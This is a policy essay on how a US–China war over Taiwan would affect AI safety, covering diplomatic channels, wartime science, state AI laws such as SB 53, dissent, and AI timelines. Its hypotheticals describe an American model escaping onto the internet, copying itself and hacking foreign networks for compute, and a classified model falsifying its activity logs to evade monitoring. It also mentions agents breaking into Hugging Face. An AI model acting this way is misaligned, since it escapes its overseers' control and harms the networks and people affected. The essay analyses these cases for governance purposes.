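Disputes over Taiwan much smaller than a war have already led China to cut off talks with the United States. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island for less than a day. In response, China canceled three kinds of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had held those talks only once, in November 2023.

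| Talks | Suspended or canceled | Resumed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defense policy | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Safety at sea and in the air | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Calls between regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Arms control | July 2024 | Not by January 2025, when Biden left office | At least 6 months |

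Military talks took much longer to resume than climate talks, even though the military talks are meant to prevent a war. Beijing seems to treat them as a favor to Washington that it can withdraw. The AI dialogue might last longer in a minor crisis because trade officials run it, and trade talks weren't among the eight channels China cut in 2022. In a war, the link to trade would be a weakness, since sanctions would probably end the trade talks immediately. China could also suspend the dialogue without a war, for example if Trump approved the $14 billion arms package he has been holding back.

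An emergency line between the US and China may go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart, even though a military hotline had existed since 2008. In a war, the two countries' leaders might still use a line between themselves because both would fear nuclear escalation, but they would probably reserve it for discussing nuclear weapons and ceasefires. An AI incident would have to look very serious before they used the line to discuss it.

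Other precedents are more hopeful. Xi agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons only four months after suspending the arms-control talks. And in September 1958, while Chinese artillery was shelling the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen, American and Chinese ambassadors began meeting in Warsaw after a nine-month break in their talks, even though their governments didn't recognize each other.

### What earlier wars did to science

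Scientists sometimes break off contact without waiting for their governments. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, many of them scientists, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists were furious, and in 1919 they founded the International Research Council, which excluded Germany and its wartime allies. The council lifted the ban only in 1926, more than seven years after the fighting stopped, and the German academies then refused to join.

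The loss of contact hurt research. In a 2018 paper, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign research with those who had relied on leading domestic research. After 1914, the first group published less in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. If AI is similar, a war would most harm safety researchers who depend on a few leading groups in the other country.

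Some ideas still got through. Albert Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in Berlin in 1915, and the astronomer Willem de Sitter passed it on from the neutral Netherlands to Arthur Eddington in Britain, who tested it during an eclipse in 1919. Singapore might play a similar role in a Taiwan war, since it has good relations with both the US and China and already hosts AI safety meetings.

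Secrecy in the Second World War had mixed results. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. This probably helped against Germany, where physicists misjudged graphite as a reactor material while the Americans withheld a better measurement. But the missing papers also drew attention. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project, so it is unclear how much his letter mattered.

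A similar silence about AI would reveal less, because frontier labs already keep most of their training methods secret. But they still publish a lot of safety research and long reports on new models. If American labs all stopped publishing these at once, Chinese analysts might infer that Washington had started a secret project, even if it hadn't. Labs could reduce this risk by continuing to publish safety methods while withholding ways to make models more capable, although some research improves both safety and capabilities.

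### Whether losing contact would raise the risk

One argument is that by ending US–China contact, a war would lead to more AI accidents and make each government more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. A dangerous model in one country can harm the other, and each country may learn things about such dangers that the other needs to know. Contact lets them share what they learn.

The first step seems right, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could as easily have reached a Chinese company. The second is also plausible, since a lab that found a way to stop models from hiding their intentions would want rivals to use it, as long as it didn't also make the rivals' models more capable. American officials reasoned this way in the early 1960s, when they spoke publicly about the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet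 Union would install something similar.

The weak part of this argument is the claim that existing contact passes on much knowledge. Skeptics can point out that the Geneva talks produced nothing public, that the incident channel has no known staff, and that the Shenzhen understanding may not exist in writing. The hotline is unfinished, so it provides no benefits that a war could end. Knowledge would also keep flowing through published papers and Chinese open-weight models, which American researchers could still download and study.

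This is a fair description of December 2026, but talks with little substance can prove valuable later. American and Chinese ambassadors met 136 times between 1955 and 1970 and reached only one formal agreement, on letting civilians go home. But in June 1962, when Beijing feared that Taiwan's government was about to invade the mainland with American help, the US ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that Washington wouldn't support an invasion. The message probably helped calm the crisis.

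A second reply is that a near-disaster would produce better contact than anything diplomats can negotiate in peacetime. The best evidence for this is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter line the following June and had it running by the end of August 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American planes were flying toward the ship.

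The crisis made leaders willing to act on ideas that earlier contact had produced. People had already been proposing a direct line for several years, so the governments had a design ready when they wanted one. Scientists had also been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. Participants helped work out how seismic instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, and some advised their governments on the 1963 treaty that banned most tests.

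Near-disasters can also worsen relations. The balloon incident led Washington to postpone its secretary of state's visit to Beijing by more than four months. The Cuban crisis was followed by cooperation in 1963, but it ended without a war. After thousands of deaths over Taiwan, relations seem more likely to resemble the hostility of 1919, at least for the first few years.

The risk from lost contact therefore depends mostly on when very capable AI arrives. If it arrives many years after the war, scientists and governments would have time to rebuild contact. If it arrives during the war or soon afterward, they would have hardly any working contact, and an accident like the following one would be much harder to handle.

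### If an American model escaped during the fighting

Suppose that in the third week of a war, an American lab discovers that a research model has got onto the internet, copied itself to rented servers in several countries, and started breaking into other networks to get more computing power. Some of those networks belong to a Chinese electricity company, and nobody in the US government ordered any of this.

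The lab's security staff would know first, perhaps within minutes. They would tell the National Security Agency, which would tell the White House. In peacetime the lab might also warn affected companies abroad, but during a war its staff could go to prison for revealing a secret project to the enemy.

The White House would have good reasons to warn Beijing. China might treat the break-in as an American attack on its power grid and retaliate in kind. China might also be the only country able to shut down the copies on Chinese servers. A large model can take more than a day to copy, so an early warning could give a Chinese hosting company time to stop the copying.

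Officials would also have strong reasons to stay silent. A warning would reveal that an important American model had failed. It might also tell the Chinese military where to find a complete copy of the weights, which China could keep and use. Some officials might welcome the damage to the Chinese grid. If the government did decide to send a warning, it would have to choose a channel. Treasury has led the AI talks, but a Treasury official might not know whom to call in Beijing, and the Chinese military might not answer the Pentagon.

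Even if the warning arrived, Beijing would have little reason to believe it, because a country that had attacked the grid deliberately would also call it an accident. Some Chinese commentators already attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times. They could easily dismiss a wartime warning as a trick to make China disconnect its own servers.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence would help. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the break-in was an accident. It expects that Washington would send a simple denial after 80% of real accidents, but would also send a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. After the denial, the chance of an accident is

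0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

Suppose Washington adds details that Beijing can check, such as the addresses of the servers, a way to recognize the model's traffic, and proof that the model is attacking American hospitals too. Because this would reveal secrets, Washington might do it after only 50% of accidents, but it would almost never do it after a real attack, say 2% of the time. Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident would then rise to 74%. In peacetime, if Beijing started at 50%, a simple denial would raise its estimate to about 73%. In this example, Washington would have to reveal secrets during a war to be believed about as much as it would be in peacetime without revealing any.

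Scientists could help with the checking. A Chinese researcher who had discussed escaped models with Americans at a Track 2 meeting could tell officials in Beijing whether the technical details made sense. Calling someone at the American lab would be even better, but neither government would be likely to allow that in the third week of a war.

Other countries might be more believable than Washington. The model would probably also be attacking networks in Singapore, Britain or Brazil, and their security agencies could independently report the same behavior. Washington could make this easier by publishing the technical details, which would also avoid having to decide whom to call. A public warning would embarrass the lab and might help criminals find the model, but hosting companies worldwide could start deleting copies at once.

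If the model came from a Chinese lab, the warning would probably come later. Local officials might hide the failure from Beijing, which might in turn hide it from everyone else. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation two days later. American companies would probably notice a Chinese model in their networks before any official in Beijing mentioned it.

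Before a war starts, the United States and China need to set up most of what would make a warning believable. They could agree now on who answers the AI channel, what technical evidence an alert should include, and which third country could check it. They could also test the channel every week; Washington and Moscow have tested theirs every hour since 1963. None of this would require either country to limit its AI or trust the other's intentions.

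## Domestic AI safety law and advocacy in wartime

An American lab whose model escaped during a war might be legally required to report the escape to a state government, whatever the US government told China. California has required frontier labs to report some serious incidents to the state since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent law. A war probably wouldn't lead to the repeal of these state laws, because there are easier ways to stop them from working.

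Repeal takes a public vote, and the law stays off the books until another vote restores it. With non-enforcement, the law remains but officials choose not to punish violations. An exemption means that the law never covered the activity. Secrecy is the hardest to notice, because the law still applies and the lab may obey it, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. In an emergency, a governor may also be able to suspend a state law temporarily, and Congress can preempt a state law by passing a federal law that overrides it.

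### What an emergency could do to each law

| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Main ways around it in a war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Suspension by the governor, a conflicting federal contract, or preemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Suspension by the governor for up to 30 days at a time, or preemption |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Its exclusion for purely military and national security systems |
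| Federal override of state AI laws | An executive order and a House draft | None needed, since it is itself a way around state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in Congress | None needed unless it passes |
| British AI bill | Not yet introduced | None needed unless it passes |

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue to collect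 them, so one official could decide not to enforce the law.

The law is narrow even in peacetime. Most of its incident categories require death, injury, or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents caused no such harm when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and the law didn't cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

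*Government Code section 8571*, published on Public.Law, lets California's governor suspend any regulatory statute during an emergency if complying with it would hinder the response. A "state of war emergency" begins automatically when an enemy attacks the state or the nation, or when the federal government warns that an attack is probable, according to FindLaw. Fighting around Taiwan might not count, but a Chinese missile strike on Guam probably would. The governor could also proclaim an ordinary state of emergency, which requires no preliminary findings, according to SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act*. Even then, it would be hard to argue that filing a short incident report would hinder a war effort.

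New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under the state's law on *Suspension of other laws*, the governor can suspend specific provisions in a disaster emergency for up to 30 days at a time. The state constitution gives emergency powers for an enemy attack to the legislature, as Albany Law School's *Exploring the Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State* explains, so the governor has to rely on ordinary statutes such as the suspension law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A lab that wanted relief in all three states would have to persuade three governors, and would probably find it easier to ask the federal government.

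The federal government is already trying to override state AI laws in peacetime. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC is right that an executive order can't do so by itself, even if the president declares a national emergency, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the power.

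The Defense Production Act might give a lab one way to avoid state penalties, because it shields companies from both lawsuits and penalties for anything they do, or fail to do, to comply with an order under the act. If the Pentagon ordered a model and required secrecy, the lab could argue that this protection covered its failure to file a report with California.

Congress could go further and preempt the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which makes preemption without new federal safety rules less likely. But a war would produce emergency spending bills that few members would dare oppose, and supporters of preemption could attach it to one.

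The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a war would not require any change to it. An American lab that supplied a model to the military and sold a version of it to European businesses would still owe European regulators documents about the commercial version. The US government can't suspend those duties, but it could forbid the lab to hand over anything the government considered sensitive.

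The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be much harder to get around, if it ever passed. It would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no exception for the military or for war. A president who wanted one would have to ask Congress for it or tell prosecutors not to enforce the ban. However, the summary applies the ban to any "person or entity," and courts usually assume that "person" excludes the federal government unless a law makes clear otherwise. Depending on the bill's full text, the ban might therefore not cover a project run by the government itself.

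Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the new Congress is more willing to regulate, but that its bills would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

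Proposed limits on military AI often let officials avoid them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight, but the defense secretary could waive the prohibition in writing, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would bar Pentagon spending on advanced AI that the secretary has found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control, so a secretary who wanted such a system could avoid the ban by never making that finding.

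Britain has no dedicated frontier AI law that the government could suspend in a war. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. If Parliament passed a bill, ministers could set parts of it aside through emergency regulations, which expire after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones.

### A classified model under SB 53

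Suppose a large lab in San Francisco trains a classified version of its best model to plan cyber operations for the Pentagon. Partway through training, staff discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to get past the lab's monitoring.

SB 53 has no general exclusion for military models, so it would cover a frontier model built for the Pentagon. Because the Pentagon is a third party, delivering the model would count as deploying it, and the lab would have to publish a transparency report. But the lab could redact whatever national security required, and would have to explain the redactions only as far as security allowed. The published report might reveal little more than basic facts such as the model's release date and the languages it supports.

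The lab probably has to report the falsified logs to the state within 15 days. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," so the lab would have nothing to report if the only danger were what the Pentagon might do with the model. But the danger here is that the model could escape from the lab. The rule on redactions doesn't exempt the lab from reporting, because it covers only documents that the lab publishes, and incident reports go to the state in confidence.

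SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If the contract forbids sharing any information about the model with people who lack a security clearance, the lab doesn't have to report a safety incident to the state. If it forbids sharing only technical details, the lab could still report the date, why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Pentagon's lawyers could therefore decide how much California learns by how they word the contract, and state officials may never see that wording.

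A lab unsure whether to report an incident would almost certainly keep quiet, because its staff could go to prison for disclosing classified information, whereas the penalty for failing to report could be $1 million. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over an incident that nobody had mentioned. The state would therefore know nothing about it, even though nobody had repealed, suspended or violated the law.

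The RAISE Act has no clause about federal contracts, so in New York the lab would have to argue that federal secrecy law overrides state law. It would probably win, but it might need a court ruling first. In either state, the lab's excuse would cover only the classified model, so if staff found the same fault in the commercial model it was built on, they would have to report that.

California could reduce the problem before a war by getting security clearances for a few officials. SB 53 also lets the state accept reports made under an equally strict federal system instead, but the federal government would have to create one. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state is still working out how to implement the law, and its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

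### Speech and dissent

People who want to slow AI down would probably lose public attention once fighting started, since newspapers and congressional committees would have more urgent concerns. They might also lose sympathy, because voters sometimes rally behind a president in a crisis. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most rallies are much smaller, and a 1995 study by John Oneal and Anna Lillian Bryan found an average gain of only 1.4 points across 41 American foreign policy crises. Big rallies also fade. George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89% after the Gulf War in 1991, but he lost the election the next year. A war over Taiwan could produce a large rally if China attacked American forces first, but voters who approved of the president might still oppose his AI policy.

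The US government went much further during the First World War. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to obstruct recruiting or encourage disobedience in the armed forces, with up to 20 years in prison. The Sedition Act of 1918 added "disloyal" language about the government or the military, and advocating cuts in the production of goods essential to the war with intent to hinder the war effort. A call to pause AI training might have fitted that last description. The government prosecuted about 2,000 people under the two laws. The socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a speech, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction.

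Congress repealed the Sedition Act a little over two years after the armistice, and since 1969 the Supreme Court has let the government punish people for advocating illegal acts only if they intend to incite imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Somebody who called for an AI slowdown during a war over Taiwan would therefore be unlikely to go to prison for it. The Espionage Act's provisions on disclosing defense secrets are still in force, though, and make no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

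Officials could also punish critics without prosecuting them, by canceling a foreign researcher's visa or revoking a security clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance in 1954 after a security board held his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. An AI researcher who lost a clearance might be unable to work on any frontier model if the labs had moved their best work into classified facilities.

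Protests outside labs would become riskier for the same reason. Police might let protesters block a lab's entrance in peacetime, but not while engineers inside were fixing the military's software. Anyone who damaged equipment could face sabotage charges, and one such act could discredit groups that had nothing to do with it.

Employees have had more influence than outside protesters. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire. Cappelletti reports that researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since endorsed the Sanders bill under their own names. During a war, managers would have less freedom to drop a military contract, and colleagues with relatives in the Navy might see a petition as a betrayal.

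Whistleblowing would remain legal through some channels. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger internally, to the attorney general or to federal authorities. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across the falsified logs by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither law protects anyone from federal prosecution for giving classified information to state officials, so an employee with a clearance would have to take it to a federal inspector general or a congressional committee cleared to hear it.

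The Manhattan Project suggests how little internal dissent can achieve during a war. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. They sent it through official channels, as secrecy required, and Truman apparently never saw it.

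### How the atomic scientists changed the law

Scientists from the same project had far more influence a few months later. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department supported. The bill would have let military officers help run atomic energy and would have imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Its sponsors hoped to pass it after a single day of hearings.

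Scientists in Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge objected. They formed associations, sent members to Washington, and explained nuclear physics to legislators and reporters. Their campaign helped stall the bill. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put atomic energy under civilian control, and Truman came to support it. Congress passed an amended version, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It gave a commission of five civilians control over the materials, the factories and the bombs.

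The scientists didn't get everything they wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress tightened the secrecy rules and gave the military a formal liaison committee. Civilian control also did little to slow the weapons program, and the US stockpile grew from about 9 atomic bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

This is good evidence that a war can lead to regulation, although the scientists succeeded only after the war ended. By then Hiroshima had made the bomb public, and people listened to the scientists because they had helped win the war. Congress also had to pass some kind of law, because the Army was running a huge industry under wartime powers and nobody had decided who should own it in peacetime.

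If a Taiwan war produced a state AI project, peace might force a similar decision, but there would be no such deadline if the labs stayed private. Researchers who had built the military's models would probably have more standing afterward than people who had spent the war calling for a pause. The safety movement's influence might therefore depend on how many of its members had joined the military work, which some of them would find hard to accept.

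### Failures in combat and anger about chips

A visible AI failure could create demand for rules sooner. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company took about a month to change its position.

Failures in battle have had less effect so far. In the Minab school strike, the victims were foreigners, the evidence was secret, and officials could dispute whether AI had been at fault. Hugging Face, by contrast, was an American company that could describe what had happened to it. A wartime failure that killed American troops or blacked out an American city would therefore be more likely to produce a law, if the public learned that AI was involved. Even then, Congress might demand more reliable weapons rather than require AI labs to be more careful.

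People who couldn't buy a car or replace a hospital scanner because of the chip shortage might resent AI companies for using scarce chips and electricity. Safety advocates could find allies among them, since both groups would want AI companies to get fewer chips and less power.

The chip shortage of 2021 is a discouraging precedent, though. It kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles, and Congress responded the next year with about $52 billion to help the industry make more chips, without limiting anyone's use of them. In a war, angry chip buyers might win a rationing rule that cut the labs' compute but required no safety tests, and they would lose interest once supplies recovered. Taking accelerators already in data centers would also do little for most of these buyers, because those chips can't run a car's brakes.

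### China

China's AI safety rules come from the Communist Party and the ministries below it, so Beijing would hardly need an emergency law to relax them. The registration rules cover only models that companies offer to the public, so a secret military model would already fall outside them. The Cairo Review explains that the official formula of "coordinating development and security" treats innovation and control as a single task. This leaves the party to decide which matters more at any moment.

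Chinese scientists warn about dangerous AI, and some advise officials. But they have no independent courts, free press or opposition party to turn to if officials ignore them. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, which later killed him. A researcher who reported a fault in a military model during a war would take a much greater risk.

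Public anger can still change policy. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, Chinese internet users accused officials of burying the evidence. Within weeks the government lowered train speeds and stopped approving new lines while it checked their safety. Passengers had posted about the crash from inside the wrecked cars. The public could not learn of a failure in a secret AI project this way.

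## How the war's timing, length and outcome change the effect

Whether a war over Taiwan raises or lowers the risks from AI depends heavily on when it starts, how long it lasts and how it ends. A three-week quarantine in 2027 might barely reduce AI labs' supply of chips but leave Washington and Beijing much more hostile to each other. A three-year war starting in 2030 could destroy most of the world's advanced chipmaking, but perhaps only after AI had taken over AI research.

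### When AI takes over AI research

A chip shortage slows AI much more while humans still do most of the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecast that this period will probably end in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They count it as over once AI is so good at research that a lab would rather have the AI alone than the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

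Their main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When adjusted to fit METR's estimates, their main model gives a median as early as February 2027.

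The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Progress then accelerated in a way their models had nearly ruled out.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more skeptical. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also think AI's effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by AI's abilities.

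These views are partly compatible, because agents that can't write a good paper can still speed up research by doing the parts whose results can be checked. They differ more on whether AI could soon continue research without humans, and nobody has shown that it can.

A war **before the change** has the best chance of lowering the risk. Human researchers would still set the pace, and a two-year blockade might delay AI by 7 to 15 months. Kapoor and colleagues argue that slower change can give institutions time to adapt, which suggests another benefit. But a war would be a poor way to get that time, because the same institutions would be busy with it.

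**During the change.** A blockade at this stage might hardly slow AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms, so if those improved ten times as fast while compute stayed constant, AI overall would improve five times as fast. But by Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold speedup without extra research compute would take about 66 times as much research labor, and the AI doing that labor would need chips too. This would still be the worst time for a war, because labs would be handing their research to AI just as secrecy reduced outside checks. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI, and perhaps its weights.

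**After the change.** Because the systems would already exist, a war could only limit how many copies the labs and armies had the chips to run. The danger of losing control of them would depend mostly on how well the labs had aligned them before the war, although a military that relied on a faulty system would be reluctant to switch it off. A war this late would also be more likely to be fought over AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has more compute.

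### A war that starts for other reasons

An earlier war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, under leaders who didn't think AI was especially important. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Beijing may want to act within a few years, before slower growth and an aging population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi is in his seventies, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that he has tied his personal legacy to gaining Taiwan in his lifetime.

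The forum post dates from a time when some of the AI 2027 forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, which left several years for such a war to come first. The new forecasts leave much less time. Suppose a war starts in the four years from January 2027, with every month equally likely. If AI overtakes human researchers in September 2027, the chance that the war starts before then is 17%, or 8 months out of 48. If AI does so in July 2028, the chance is 38%. American officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, so the real chances are probably lower. The post's argument is much stronger if Kapoor and colleagues are right that the change is still many years away.

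Leaders might also discover AI's importance during the war, for example if a model found a way into the enemy's command network. Officials would have to decide within days who controlled the model and whether anyone could inspect it. Washington's experience of restricting dangerous models would help only partly, since a government can worry about hacking without having thought about AI that improves itself.

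### Weeks, a year or several years

Of the possible conflicts, a short quarantine would most clearly do more harm than good for AI safety. In one scenario in *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, American warships escort merchant ships through, and both sides back down after several weeks. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese troops die. Companies have several weeks' worth of chips in stock, so AI labs would barely notice the interruption.

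The political effects would last longer. The same report predicts that controls on chip exports to China would continue or expand, and that chipmakers would face more pressure to leave Taiwan. It rates the chance that countries ban technology cooperation with China as medium after a minor conflict and high after a major war. The quarantine would therefore create much of the mistrust that a war would, without delaying AI development long enough to help safety researchers. It might also help by frightening both governments into finishing their crisis hotlines.

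A blockade would have to last for months to have much effect. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 wargames that simulated a blockade for up to 20 weeks. If nothing got through, Taiwan's electricity would fall to 20% of its normal level in the ninth week, when the coal ran out. At that level all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). TSMC's peacetime needs would take up 40% of the remaining power. The government could therefore give the fabs priority for electricity for about two months, but hardly for a year.

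In one CSIS game, American and Taiwanese convoys eventually got enough fuel through. Electricity production fell to 35% at one point but recovered by the end of the 20 weeks. The convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. CSIS also found pressure to escalate at every level of violence. A blockade therefore seems fairly unlikely to last a whole year, since convoys might break it, Taiwan might give in, or the fighting might escalate beyond a blockade.

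If it did last a year and stopped all new chips, it would delay AI by about 4 to 7 months, estimated with the same method as for the two-year blockade. That is enough time to finish some alignment experiments and improve monitoring, but not enough to train many new researchers.

A long war that destroyed the fabs would cause the longest delay, because rebuilding them might take four to six years. Wuthnow warns in *China's Use of Force on Taiwan* that an invasion could turn into a quagmire like Russia's in Ukraine and threaten the Chinese regime itself. But software would keep improving, and wartime habits would have years to become normal. By the third year, many AI researchers might never have worked at a lab that could publish its safety results. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI might also take over AI research during the war, using chips the labs already had.

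### What each ending would leave behind

| Ending | Chips | Mistrust | State control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A settlement that trades chip access for peace | Taiwan's output returns within months, and China gets more of it | High, but the governments are talking | Could ease |
| Chinese control of Taiwan | The fabs stop, perhaps for good | Very high | Tightens in both countries |
| A failed invasion | The damage varies, and China loses most foreign chips | Very high | Tightens, most of all in China |
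| A frozen conflict | Output partly recovers while new fabs go elsewhere | High for decades | Stays, because the war never formally ends |

A settlement might come before any invasion. China could impose a blockade or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. American officials who didn't expect very powerful AI might see this as a minor concession that would open a market for American companies.

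Conceding China an equal share of new chips after a blockade could greatly reduce the American lead in compute. Suppose the blockade has held the American stock at 0.72 of the world's prewar compute and the Chinese stock at 0.10, and the fabs then go back to adding 0.6 of that total a year. If the two countries split the new chips equally, after a year the United States has 1.02 and China has 0.40. The United States then has about 2.5 times as much compute as China, down from about 7 times, which leaves the leading lab much less time to stop and fix a faulty model.

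But a settlement is also the only one of these endings that would require the two governments to negotiate about chips. Washington could ask for something in return, such as inspections of the data centers that received them. China might accept conditions during a shortage that it would refuse when chips were plentiful. American negotiators would have to know they wanted inspections, though, and they would be under pressure to end the war quickly.

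Even if China controlled Taiwan, it probably wouldn't have working fabs, because foreign suppliers would cut them off. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that this dependence discourages an invasion, and that China would be tempted to seize TSMC's factories and move straight to the technological frontier if TSMC didn't need foreign suppliers. China might still learn something from captured equipment and from engineers who stayed, but it would struggle to make the engineers cooperate.

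Occupying Taiwan would also be difficult. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) estimates that about 6.5 million Taiwanese identify with the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers hostile. For comparison, China detained up to a million people in its Xinjiang crackdown. Beijing would want AI to monitor so many people it distrusted, so Chinese labs might end up working mainly for the police. ChinaTalk's *War for Taiwan* assumes a fairly smooth Chinese victory without nuclear weapons and still concludes that China's economic and diplomatic position would probably be much worse. Having lost Taiwan and its fabs, Washington might see AI as its best remaining advantage and be even less willing to slow its development.

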